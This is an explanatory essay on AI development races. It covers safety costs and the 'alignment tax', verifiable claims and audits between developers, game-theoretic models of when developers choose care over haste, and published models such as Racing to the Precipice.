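# Verifiable claims between AI developers: audits, shared testing, bounties and compute attestation as ways to calm a race

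## Why AI developers might want to check one another

An AI race is a competition in which AI developers gain by being first, which tempts them to spend less time or effort on safety. The main competitors are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Training is the long and expensive computation that turns data into a working model. Alongside training, developers do a good deal of safety work. They test what the model can do, look for ways people could misuse it, correct unintended behavior, and guard the model's files against theft. This work takes time, and it uses staff and computing power that could go into the next model.

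Suppose two companies are each a few weeks from releasing a model, and each has found something odd in its model's behavior that would take three months to understand. A company with no competitor would probably take the three months. But with a rival close behind, a company that waits may lose customers, investors and some of its best researchers, and if new models can help build their successors, it may never regain the lead. So both companies cut the testing short. This can happen without either being reckless, as long as each suspects that the other is about to release, even if both are wrong.

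A second reason developers may do too little is that much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, described safety as expensive and as a common good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whoever pays. When the danger is human extinction, a developer that pays for precautions receives only a small part of their benefit.

If developers cut corners partly because they fear what rivals might be doing, one remedy is to let them check one another's work. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that cooperation between developers on safety depends on trust. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed ways for developers to make verifiable claims, which are statements that are precise enough to be proved false and that others can check against evidence. They wanted these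 claims to answer questions such as whether a developer's competitors will follow best practices or cut corners to gain an advantage.

### What safety costs

Safety cost is the money, performance or time a developer gives up to make its system safe. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, observed in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (first posted 2017) that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much one has to sacrifice for safety.

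Safety measures require a developer to give up two things. The first is some money, computing power and performance. A second model that watches the first for signs of trouble needs its own chips, and a system that waits for a person to approve each important step gets less done in a day. The second is the developer's position relative to its rivals, which suffers when it takes longer than they do. A three-month delay does little harm to that position if the nearest competitor is two years behind, but may do a great deal if the competitor is two weeks behind. It does none if the competitor stops for the same three months. Better safety research can reduce the resources and performance lost and can shorten the delay, but how much a given delay hurts the developer's position depends on what its competitors do in the meantime.

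*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes a similar distinction, splitting the direct cost in two. A system can compete on performance, on cost (what it takes to build and run) or on date (how soon it exists). How much each matters depends on how AI develops. In one scenario, the first system to pass a certain level improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system arrives 100 days later then loses, even if that system is twice as capable at half the price. In another scenario, AI systems take over the economy over several decades. A delay of 100 days then hardly matters, and small differences in price and quality decide which designs spread.

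Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, guessed how long the delay might be in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on the technical explainer site Arbital. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He compared a responsible project that hurries where it can with a careless one that cuts every possible corner, assuming both had the same ideas and similar computing power. He thought the responsible project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the careless project takes one year, the responsible one takes at least eighteen months. The two-year figure applies only when the careless project takes more than four years.

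Yudkowsky's evidence consists of analogies from engineering. NASA has written nearly bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. He also listed delays he expected in AI itself, such as waiting for people to approve major steps, doing without rented cloud computers, and halting the whole project when something strange happens instead of trying patches until it runs again. None of this measures the delay, so a reader could accept every analogy and still doubt the 50% figure. But even half that delay would matter a great deal between companies a few months apart.

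Many researchers call the sacrifices made for safety the "alignment tax". Alignment, in Christiano's usage, is the work of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk Christiano gave in 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and notes that he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having a competent one. The tax is whatever he gives up by insisting on the first. He posted the talk's slides online as *ai alignment landscape*, and a reader's summary below them says that one job of policy is to make society better able to pay the tax. The other response is to reduce the tax through research.

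The word "tax" can mislead, since no government collects it and, according to LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry, it covers developers' time, extra computing power and weaker performance as well as money. The term has also come to be used more narrowly. Wiktionary quotes a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues on training language models to follow instructions, in which the tax is a loss of ability on particular tasks. They wanted to avoid this loss because it gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but unaligned. The narrower sense leaves out the position a developer loses in a race, so "safety cost" is the better term for discussing races.

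The alignment tax could be zero, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, or so high that making a system safe destroys all its usefulness. According to LessWrong's entry, the truth is probably somewhere in between. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers' long-standing prediction of a significant tax looks less and less likely to hold. A negative tax would mean that aligned systems have an overall advantage over unaligned ones. If that held for all safety work, developers would do the work without being asked and would have little need to check on each other. But a method that improves the finished model can still take months to get right, and a developer in a race may feel that it doesn't have that much time.

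### Two explanations of what calms a race

One explanation is that a race eases once safe systems are nearly as cheap and capable as unsafe ones. Christiano reasoned in his 2017 post that as long as safety makes systems more expensive or less capable, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could prevent this, but he called enforcement a headache within one country and worse between countries, because a country that held back its own AI industry could be overtaken by a less prudent one. The greater the disadvantage of safe systems, the harder it is to coordinate, so he argued that researchers should reduce that disadvantage.

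Christiano's ideal was a safe system that matched the best anyone could build by any means, without needing much more data or computing power and without ruling out any technique. He would count a method as a success if the share of resources that goes to alignment falls toward zero as systems become more powerful. He thought this might be possible, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* in August 2019, he put the chance at least at one in three that researchers would solve the problem on paper, with no additional engineering effort. He added that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, would put it far lower.

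The other explanation is that a race eases once each developer has good evidence that the others are being careful. A developer may be willing to accept a heavy safety burden if its rivals do too, but it cannot tell whether they do. Brundage and colleagues expected verifiable claims to reduce the pressure to cut corners. They did not think verification would be enough by itself, and they warned that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

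These explanations are compatible, and Christiano held something close to both. In *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk* (2019), Eli Rose was puzzled by the plan of making AI safe through research, since a company can design a very safe car and change nothing if few people buy it. Christiano replied that success combines making safety easy with getting people to care about it or regulate it. If safe methods are competitive, fairly mild coordination may be enough, and developers in the lead could accept a handicap roughly proportional to their lead. Rose took this to mean that social solutions look much more tractable when the efficiency gap is below about 10%, though nobody in the exchange tried to derive that number.

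Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* connects the two in the same way. If everyone coordinated to keep resources out of unsafe systems, the size of the gap would not matter. But a larger gap strengthens the incentive to defect and lets a few defectors do more harm, because money invested in more efficient systems compounds faster. Suppose safe investments grow by 8% a year and unsafe ones by 10%. The unsafe holdings then double relative to the safe ones in about 38 years. If the unsafe ones grow by 20% a year, this doubling takes less than seven years.

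Still, the explanations predict different things. If cost determines whether developers take precautions, they will take cheap ones even when nobody is watching and drop expensive ones even when they can see their rivals taking them. If evidence about rivals determines it, a precaution will become more common once rivals can see each other taking it, even if its cost stays the same. Real events rarely allow a clean comparison, since a precaution often becomes cheaper and easier to observe at about the same time.

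### Two games

The right explanation depends partly on what the developers want. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers two standard scenarios. In both, two developers each choose whether to test a model fully or skip some tests.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer most prefers to skip testing while its rival tests, because it then gets to market first. Its second choice is for both to test, its third is for both to skip, and its last is to test alone and fall behind. Each developer does better by skipping whatever its rival does, so both skip and end up worse off than if both had tested. Evidence that a rival is testing doesn't solve this by itself, because a developer that is certain of it can still skip and win. Evidence becomes useful when cheating has consequences, such as legal penalties or, in a long relationship,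 the loss of the other company's cooperation the following year.

An assurance game differs only in the order of the top two outcomes. Each developer now likes it best when both test, perhaps because it would rather share a market than risk a disaster to win one. Testing alone is still the worst result, so each developer will test if it expects its rival to test and skip if it doesn't. Both can get stuck skipping, although they would prefer that both test, because neither is confident enough about the other. Good evidence that each will test could be enough to get them both testing.

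The burden of safety testing matters in both games. In the assurance game, a lighter burden means a developer loses less by being the only one to test, so each needs less confidence in the other before it will test. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lighter burden reduces what a developer gains by skipping tests. If that gain shrinks enough, the game becomes an assurance game, or testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A larger prize for coming first has the opposite effect.

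Outsiders cannot easily tell from developers' statements alone whether the developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. A chief executive who says the company would slow down if its competitors did is describing an assurance game. But an executive in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say the same thing, since the company would profit if its competitors believed it and slowed down.

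### What a rival would want to know

A worried competitor might want to check claims of three kinds, which call for very different evidence.

Some claims are about a finished model, for example that it gives no useful help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. An outsider who can question the model can test this without seeing how the company built it. But the tests cover only a sample of what people might ask, and the outsider needs some assurance that the tested model is the one customers get.

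Other claims concern how a company works. For example, a company might claim that it releases no model until its safety team has approved it, or that it devotes a fixed share of its computing power to safety research. Questioning a model reveals little about whether such claims are true. The checker has to read internal records and talk to staff, and has to do so repeatedly, because a company that follows its rules at first may bend them later.

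A developer may also claim restraint, for example that it has not started a training run above a certain size. Such claims bear most directly on the fear of losing position, since a developer that has paused fears most that another has not. They are also the hardest to support. Evidence that a training run took place is easy to recognize, but showing that none did requires a checker to account for all the computing power the company could have used, including any it rents or hides.

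An attempt to check an AI developer's claims can be judged partly by what exactly the developer claimed and who did the checking. A claim such as "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test, and a company can pass a narrow test that doesn't cover what its rivals worry about. It also matters whether the developer could choose the checkers, pay them or stop them from publishing.

Competitors may learn a great deal about a model's faults from a public report without learning whether the company would delay a release to fix them. An inspection thorough enough to find that out may expose trade secrets, or show a competitor how far behind it is and give it a reason to hurry.

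A check can calm a race only if some developer tests longer, waits or holds back because of what it learned about another. Whether any developer has done so is the hardest of the four questions to answer from outside, because companies delay models for many reasons and seldom say which one was decisive.

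## The 2019 argument that cooperation depends on trust

In July 2019, three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, tried to explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* why companies that would prefer to build safe AI might still fail to do so. They counted a system as responsibly developed if most people would find its risks tolerable and accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. A company that meets this standard tests its systems during development and is willing to delay a release or abandon a project. Responsibility comes in degrees, but they treated it as all or nothing to keep the argument simple.

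### Why ordinary incentives may be too weak

Companies in most industries have three outside reasons to make safe products. Customers pay less for dangerous ones, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell and colleagues thought all three apply to AI, but more weakly than in other industries.

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognize it. The buyer of a complex AI model can't easily do this, much as an airline passenger can't judge the software that helps fly the plane. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if a single failure could be catastrophic. The companies may not know the risks either, because neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. An overconfident company will do too little to make its systems safe, even if its customers care a great deal about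 safety.

Lawsuits work badly when the harm is spread thinly or falls on people who never bought the product. If a court system buys a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, the bias harms the defendants but may not harm the court system. Nobody can easily hold one company responsible for a general loss of trust in what people read online. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters.

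Regulation could make up for some of this, but regulators would need a detailed understanding of a technology that changes quickly, and companies can move to another country. Sudden progress would make matters worse, because a company whose system was years ahead of all others might undermine its competitors before customers or courts could react.

A company has to weigh these weak rewards against what it loses by being careful. The first company to market can secure scarce chips, data and researchers, and can make it hard for its users to switch. But Askell and colleagues acknowledged that later entrants sometimes do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Their argument covers the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

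### How a race becomes a collective action problem

When companies in a race all cut their safety work to keep up, they stay in roughly the same order but have riskier systems. In principle, the cuts could continue until even the winner gains almost nothing.

Askell and colleagues described this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each believes it is in its own interest not to. They adapted the definition from the social theorist Jon Elster, who required that each side do better by defecting whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Their looser version requires only that each side do better by defecting given what it expects the others to do, so it also covers an assurance game in which each side defects because it expects the other to.

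In this argument, cooperation means only that companies maintain an acceptable level of safety work. They can still compete over everything else. Price wars and competition that cuts safety are both collective action problems for the companies involved, but price wars benefit customers, while cutting safety also harms the public.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, trust between competitors matters most while an industry is new and these outside pressures are weak.

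### Five factors and four strategies

A company must choose between care and haste without knowing which its rival will choose. If it is careful, it does worse when its rival is hasty than when its rival is careful too. If it is hasty, its result also depends on the rival. The company weighs the possible results of each option by how likely it thinks the rival is to be careful, then picks the option with the better expected result. Its choice depends on one probability and four results, so a change in any of these five can tip it toward care.

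Askell and colleagues used "high trust" to mean that a company assigns a high probability to its rival being careful. "Shared upside" is a large gain when both are careful. "Low exposure" means that a company loses little by being careful when its rival is not, and "low advantage" means that it gains little by being hasty when its rival is careful. "Shared downside" is a large loss for both when both are hasty.

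OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a post published with the paper, gives examples. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, a manufacturer that switched had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because they could not sell there (low exposure). A company that departs from the USB connector standard gains little, because its plugs will not fit most devices (low advantage). After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry paid for a private body to evaluate its plants, since an accident at one can damage public trust in all of them (shared downside). The solder and USB examples require hardly any trust, because a company that loses little by being careful alone, or gains little by cheating, does not need to know much about its competitors.

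Trust and the other four factors affect each other. A company with more to gain from cooperating is more likely to cooperate, which gives its rivals a reason to trust it. Trust can therefore build on itself. It can also collapse, for example when one company misreads another's behavior and responds by cutting its own safety work. Askell and colleagues noted that some forgiveness can keep a single mistake from causing this.

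They proposed four strategies. One was to correct mistaken beliefs, such as that companies can safely ignore the risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. Companies may also be more willing to cooperate once they know that others share their concerns. By 2019 many researchers had signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which include a commitment to avoid an arms race.

Another strategy was joint research on problems that every developer faces. Companies could build shared tests and datasets, or develop defenses against faked images and audio. This might make precautions cheaper and would also let each company see some of what the others were working on.

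Companies could also open more of their work to outsiders by explaining their decisions about what to release, letting visitors into their laboratories, or paying people who find flaws. Askell and colleagues did not want full openness, since companies have good reasons to protect private data and systems that are easy to misuse. They suggested that rivals open up gradually, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any one step. They pointed to autonomous weapons, where some parties had cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason to refuse strict rules.

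The remaining strategy was to reward high safety standards and penalize low ones. Rewards could include praise, money, or early access to the newest computing hardware, and penalties could include fines.

### A worked example

A small game with invented numbers, which is not in the paper, shows how the factors combine. Two developers each choose to be careful or hasty without knowing what the other will choose. If both are hasty, each gets 0. The other results depend on four quantities:

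- *g* is what each developer gains when both are careful.
- *c* is the direct cost of being careful, which a developer pays whatever its rival does.
- *d* is the damage to a careful developer when a hasty rival gets ahead of it.
- *t* is what a hasty developer gets when its rival is careful.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | *g* − *c* | −*d* − *c* |
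| **Developer is hasty** | *t* | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability, in the developer's own view, that its rival will be careful. On average, care brings *p*(*g* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(−*d* − *c*), which simplifies to *p*(*g* + *d*) − *d* − *c*. Haste brings *pt*. Care is better when

*p*(*g* + *d*) − *d* − *c* > *pt*

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*g* + *d* − *t*) > *c* + *d*. As long as *g* + *d* is larger than *t*, care therefore pays when

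*p* > (*c* + *d*)/(*g* + *d* − *t*)

The right-hand side is a threshold, the confidence in its rival that a developer needs before it will be careful.

Suppose *g* is 10, *t* is 4 and *d* is 6. If *c* is 3, the threshold is 9/12, or 0.75. A developer that thinks its rival is 70% likely to be careful will then be hasty. If both developers think this way, each ends up with 0, although each could have had 7.

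If *c* falls to 0, the threshold falls only to 0.5, because a developer that expects its rival to be hasty still fears being overtaken, even when precautions are free. If *c* rises to 6, the threshold reaches 1. When *c* is above 6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and no evidence about the rival will make caution the better choice. With both *c* and *d* at 0, the threshold is 0 and neither developer needs to check the other, because a developer loses nothing by being careful alone.

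| Threshold when *g* = 10 and *t* = 4 | *c* = 0 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***d* = 6** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| ***d* = 3** | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| ***d* = 0** | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Four of the five factors match a symbol directly: *p* is trust, *g* is the shared upside, *d* is exposure and *t* is the advantage from cheating. The fifth, shared downside, is the payoff of 0 that each developer gets when both are hasty. If each lost 3 instead, the threshold with *c* at 3 and *d* at 6 would fall from 0.75 to 0.67. No factor is specific to the direct cost *c*, but OpenAI listed cheaper precautions under low advantage. That fits the game, because a hasty developer avoids the cost of precautions.

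### What could make a developer careful

If *c* is 3 and *d* is 6, a developer that gives its rival a 60% chance of being careful is well short of the 75% it needs. Researchers could change its decision by finding safety techniques cheap enough to bring *c* below 1.2. Verification could change it by raising *p* above 0.75. Early detection could also reduce *d*, because a developer that learns within days that its rival is skipping tests can change its plans before it has fallen far behind. This would change the decision if *d* fell below 1.5.

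Each of these has limits. Verification raises *p* only if the rival is careful. If inspectors find that the rival has been skipping tests, *p* falls, and a careful developer may stop being careful. Lowering *d* has no effect once *c* reaches 6 (see the last column of the table), because the developer is then better off cheating even if it doesn't fear being overtaken. Early detection may still help at that point if it also lowers *t*, for example because customers leave a company that others have caught cheating. With *t* at 2 instead of 4, evidence about the rival could matter until *c* reached 8.

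Where the threshold is below 1, imperfect evidence can be enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that verification could fall well short of certainty and still support an agreement between states racing to build AI far more capable than people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise places rival nations in an assurance game, which is what the two developers face here when *c* is 3. Both arguments depend on the rivals believing that a race is very dangerous. A government or company that thinks the danger is small may see itself in a prisoner's dilemma instead.

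Some companies have written conditions of this kind into their own rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1*, which took effect in April 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to bring the risks of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It changed this because of what it described as a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

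Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models, as needed, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model (a small *d* in the game), it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument (a high *p*), it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It also promises a serious effort, though not necessarily a delay, when a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost (a low *c*).

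Anthropic also kept the freedom to pause in other circumstances. But it expected that it would often lack the information to know whether these situations applied, so a competitor that cannot show it is careful may never trigger Anthropic's promise to match it. OpenAI has planned for the opposite case, in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, after confirming that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Both companies consider their rivals' conduct relevant to their own, but these rules are promises about future behavior and don't show that either company has yet waited because of what it learned about another.

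### Objections

The game has only two players, while a real developer may have several close rivals. Suppose it has four, any of which could overtake it, and it thinks each is 90% likely to be careful. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four are careful is about 66%, below the threshold of 75%. Askell and colleagues left the effect of the number of developers to further research.

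Cooperation may be easier in a small industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites Mancur Olson's argument that large groups need penalties to stop members from leaving the work to others, while in a small group one member may care enough about the result to do more than its share. Tests of this theory have had conflicting results. The few companies at the front of a race may also be very close together, which Askell and colleagues expected to make cooperation harder because each then has more to gain by cheating.

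A more serious worry is that the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system may gain a lasting advantage, leaving its rivals no later chance to punish it for cheating. Askell and colleagues conceded that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game played only once, which would weaken companies' incentives to cooperate. But they expected a real race to involve many interactions, in which companies could build trust early and retaliate later. They therefore thought that one-round games make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are.

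The worked example shows how much retaliation could help. Suppose the rival can see what the developer does and always answers haste with haste. The developer can no longer get *t* by cheating, so haste brings it 0. The threshold becomes (*c* + *d*)/(*g* + *d*) and now applies to the chance that the rival answers care with care. With *c* at 7, where no evidence could help before, the threshold is 13/16, or about 0.81. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise found, in a formal model of two firms that respond to each other over time, that the firms can restrain themselves if the risk of a shared disaster is high enough.

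This reply is convincing for ordinary releases, when both companies expect to be in business next year. It is much weaker for the last months before a system that could settle the race. Askell and colleagues thought that if progress came in a sudden leap, measures agreed in advance, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, might work better than markets and lawsuits. They also cited OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A company would have to keep that promise when it was most tempted to break it.

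The remaining objection is that companies have little power to punish one another. The American chemical industry set up a program called Responsible Care in 1989, after a series of accidents damaged its reputation. Member companies assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox studied the program, the trade association had not expelled anyone for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can impose on each other. King and Lenox found no evidence that members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. In some comparisons members improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between companies.

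Askell and colleagues cited this study and accepted that self-regulation may need meaningful sanctions to succeed. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's private evaluator, which has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. OpenAI also expected legal and political mechanisms to play an important part.

In the game, a fine for haste has the same effect on a developer's choice as an equal cut in *c*. If *c* is 7, a fine of 2 lowers the threshold to about 0.92, so good evidence about the rival can matter again. A fine of 7 lowers it to 0.5. But the regulator could fine hasty developers only if it could identify them.

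## What mathematical models say about safety cost and information

In the game above, a developer was either careful or hasty, and its confidence in its rival was taken as given. In other models, developers or rival states choose how much safety to give up, and some models also vary what each side knows about the other. Most of the numbers in these models are illustrative, so the models are better for showing how cost and information interact than for predicting how dangerous a real race will be.

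### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), on which much of this work builds, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 therefore runs a 20% risk of disaster.

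A team gets 1 if it builds a successful system, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues called *e* "enmity". If it is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company could have high enmity in this sense without hating its rivals, simply because second place is worth so little.

Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, whereas capabilities vary over a range of *µ* points. When *µ* is large, the points lost to safety are therefore few compared with the differences in capability between teams.

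Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In one case, *µ* is 1 and two teams with an enmity of 1 know nobody's capability, not even their own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 0.6 and its system works nine times in ten, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. Both teams have a reason to keep lowering their safety levels until they reach the equilibrium at 0.5.

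The general rule comes from weighing a small cut in safety, *ε*. With *n* teams, the cut raises a team's chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *es* more than letting another team succeed. But the cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the one case in *n* that the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when *es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. If *µ* is 2, the same two teams keep complete safety. Lowering the level to 0.9 would raise a team's chance of winning only to 0.55, and it could then expect 0.49 instead of 0.5.

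### Knowing how capable a rival is

If each team instead knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. For the two teams above, this is half of each team's capability. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks because it would probably lose otherwise.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level, *s*, depends on its margin over the second team, *Δ*. To overtake, the second team must set its safety more than *Δ* below the leader's, so its expected payoff is at most *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if the margin is large enough. With an enmity of 1 and a margin of 0.25,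 the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***µ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| ***µ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| ***µ* = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |

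Lowering the cost of safety reduces the risk in every column, while giving teams more knowledge tends to raise it. A team that knows nothing has to pick one safety level for every situation it might be in, and in many of those situations a cut would add risk without changing who wins. With more knowledge, the team can cut safety in just those situations where it benefits from doing so, which are when it is weak or its rival is close.

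The risk was always lowest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own, but which of the other two conditions is riskier can vary. With enmity (*e*) and *µ* both at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public. Adding teams can also cancel the benefit of ignorance. With five teams, *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2, the risk is 60% even when no capabilities are known.

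None of this counts against verifying safety work, because the teams in the model learn about capability, not about how careful their rivals are. They also choose their safety levels once, at the same time, so they couldn't respond to evidence of a rival's care. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that friendlier teams might agree to take more care than the equilibrium predicts, but warned that secrecy could hinder the trust such an agreement needs.

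The result matters for designing checks. If an auditor's report shows that a company is three weeks from catching up with the leader, the leader has a reason to hurry, even if the rest of the report is reassuring.

### When small leads matter more

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and each has a performance *k*, equal to its capability minus its safety level. The first state wins with probability

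e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If the first state's performance is 0.2 higher, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10.

More decisive races were usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determined whether public or private knowledge of capabilities was safer. In one set of simulations, public knowledge was safer when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When luck matters a lot, close rivals gain little by cutting safety, and states that can see they are far behind have less reason to take risks.

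Emery-Xu and colleagues expected races to become more decisive as the technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It then spent far more on building the bomb, and less on safety relative to that spending. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities could help early on but do harm near the end, when developers would most want to know what their rivals are doing.

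Their historical cases give the model only mixed support. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that a close rival was ahead, and the American satellite program sped up, as the model predicts. They attributed the missile race of the same years to a lack of public knowledge. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the United States hurried to build its own because it believed it was behind. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. But it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the buildup came after it knew it was ahead.

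### Spending safety gains on speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, making safety less burdensome always reduced the risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found an exception in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, states decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they know how to use it more safely. If they have been avoiding the most dangerous version, research that makes that version safer can tempt them to use it. The extra risk can cancel or outweigh the benefit of the research.

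A small example, with invented numbers that are not in the paper, shows how this can happen. Two developers can each release a cautious system with a 2% risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% risk. Only the winner's system matters. A powerful system beats a cautious one 70% of the time, and otherwise the odds are even. Winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 0.4, and a disaster is worth 0. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful system. A developer can expect:

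| Risk of the powerful system | Developer's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival chooses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | Cautious | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| **20%** | Powerful | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| **10%** | Cautious | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| **10%** | Powerful | 0.75 | 0.63 |

When the powerful system carries a 20% risk, this is an assurance game, and both developers can settle on caution, with a risk of 2%. If safety research halves the powerful system's risk to 10%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and both developers choose the powerful system. For developers who had settled on caution, the research therefore raises the overall risk from 2% to 10%. If both had already been releasing powerful systems, the same research would halve the overall risk.

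So the effect of the research depends on which option it improves. If researchers had also made the cautious system more competitive, so that it won 45% of its contests with a powerful one instead of 30%, both developers could have stayed cautious. That improvement is much closer to Christiano's goal of safe systems that are as useful as unsafe ones. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduced an interactive version of related models, concluded that technical safety research may not be enough without thought about how people deploy and govern it.

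*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, subsidizing the more safety-conscious developers does not reliably make the race safer when they are only slightly more safety-conscious than their competitors.

A developer can easily measure some of a safeguard's direct burdens, such as the extra computing power that a filter uses and the harmless requests that it wrongly refuses. These figures leave out staff time and how far a company falls behind through delay. They also don't reliably predict how much safety a developer will choose. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with *µ* at 2 and an enmity of 1, each point of safety always reduces speed by one point. Yet the risk of disaster is 0 for two teams that know neither team's capability, 42% for two that know both, and 80% for ten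 that know none.

### Rivals that can see and respond

Real developers make many decisions and can react to one another. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game with this feature, designed by Domingos and Han. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine on average. Unsafe development earns a company more in every round, whatever the other company does. But the more often a company chooses it, the more likely it is to lose everything at the end.

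In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race of this kind. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. An evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, reproduced the pattern with a few simple rules for responding to an opponent. This gives some support to the idea that developers take more care when they have evidence that their rivals do. It also means that evidence of a rival's carelessness can make a developer less careful, and that a developer that is behind may take risks even when its rival is behaving well. It is uncertain how far a game played by volunteers applies to companies.

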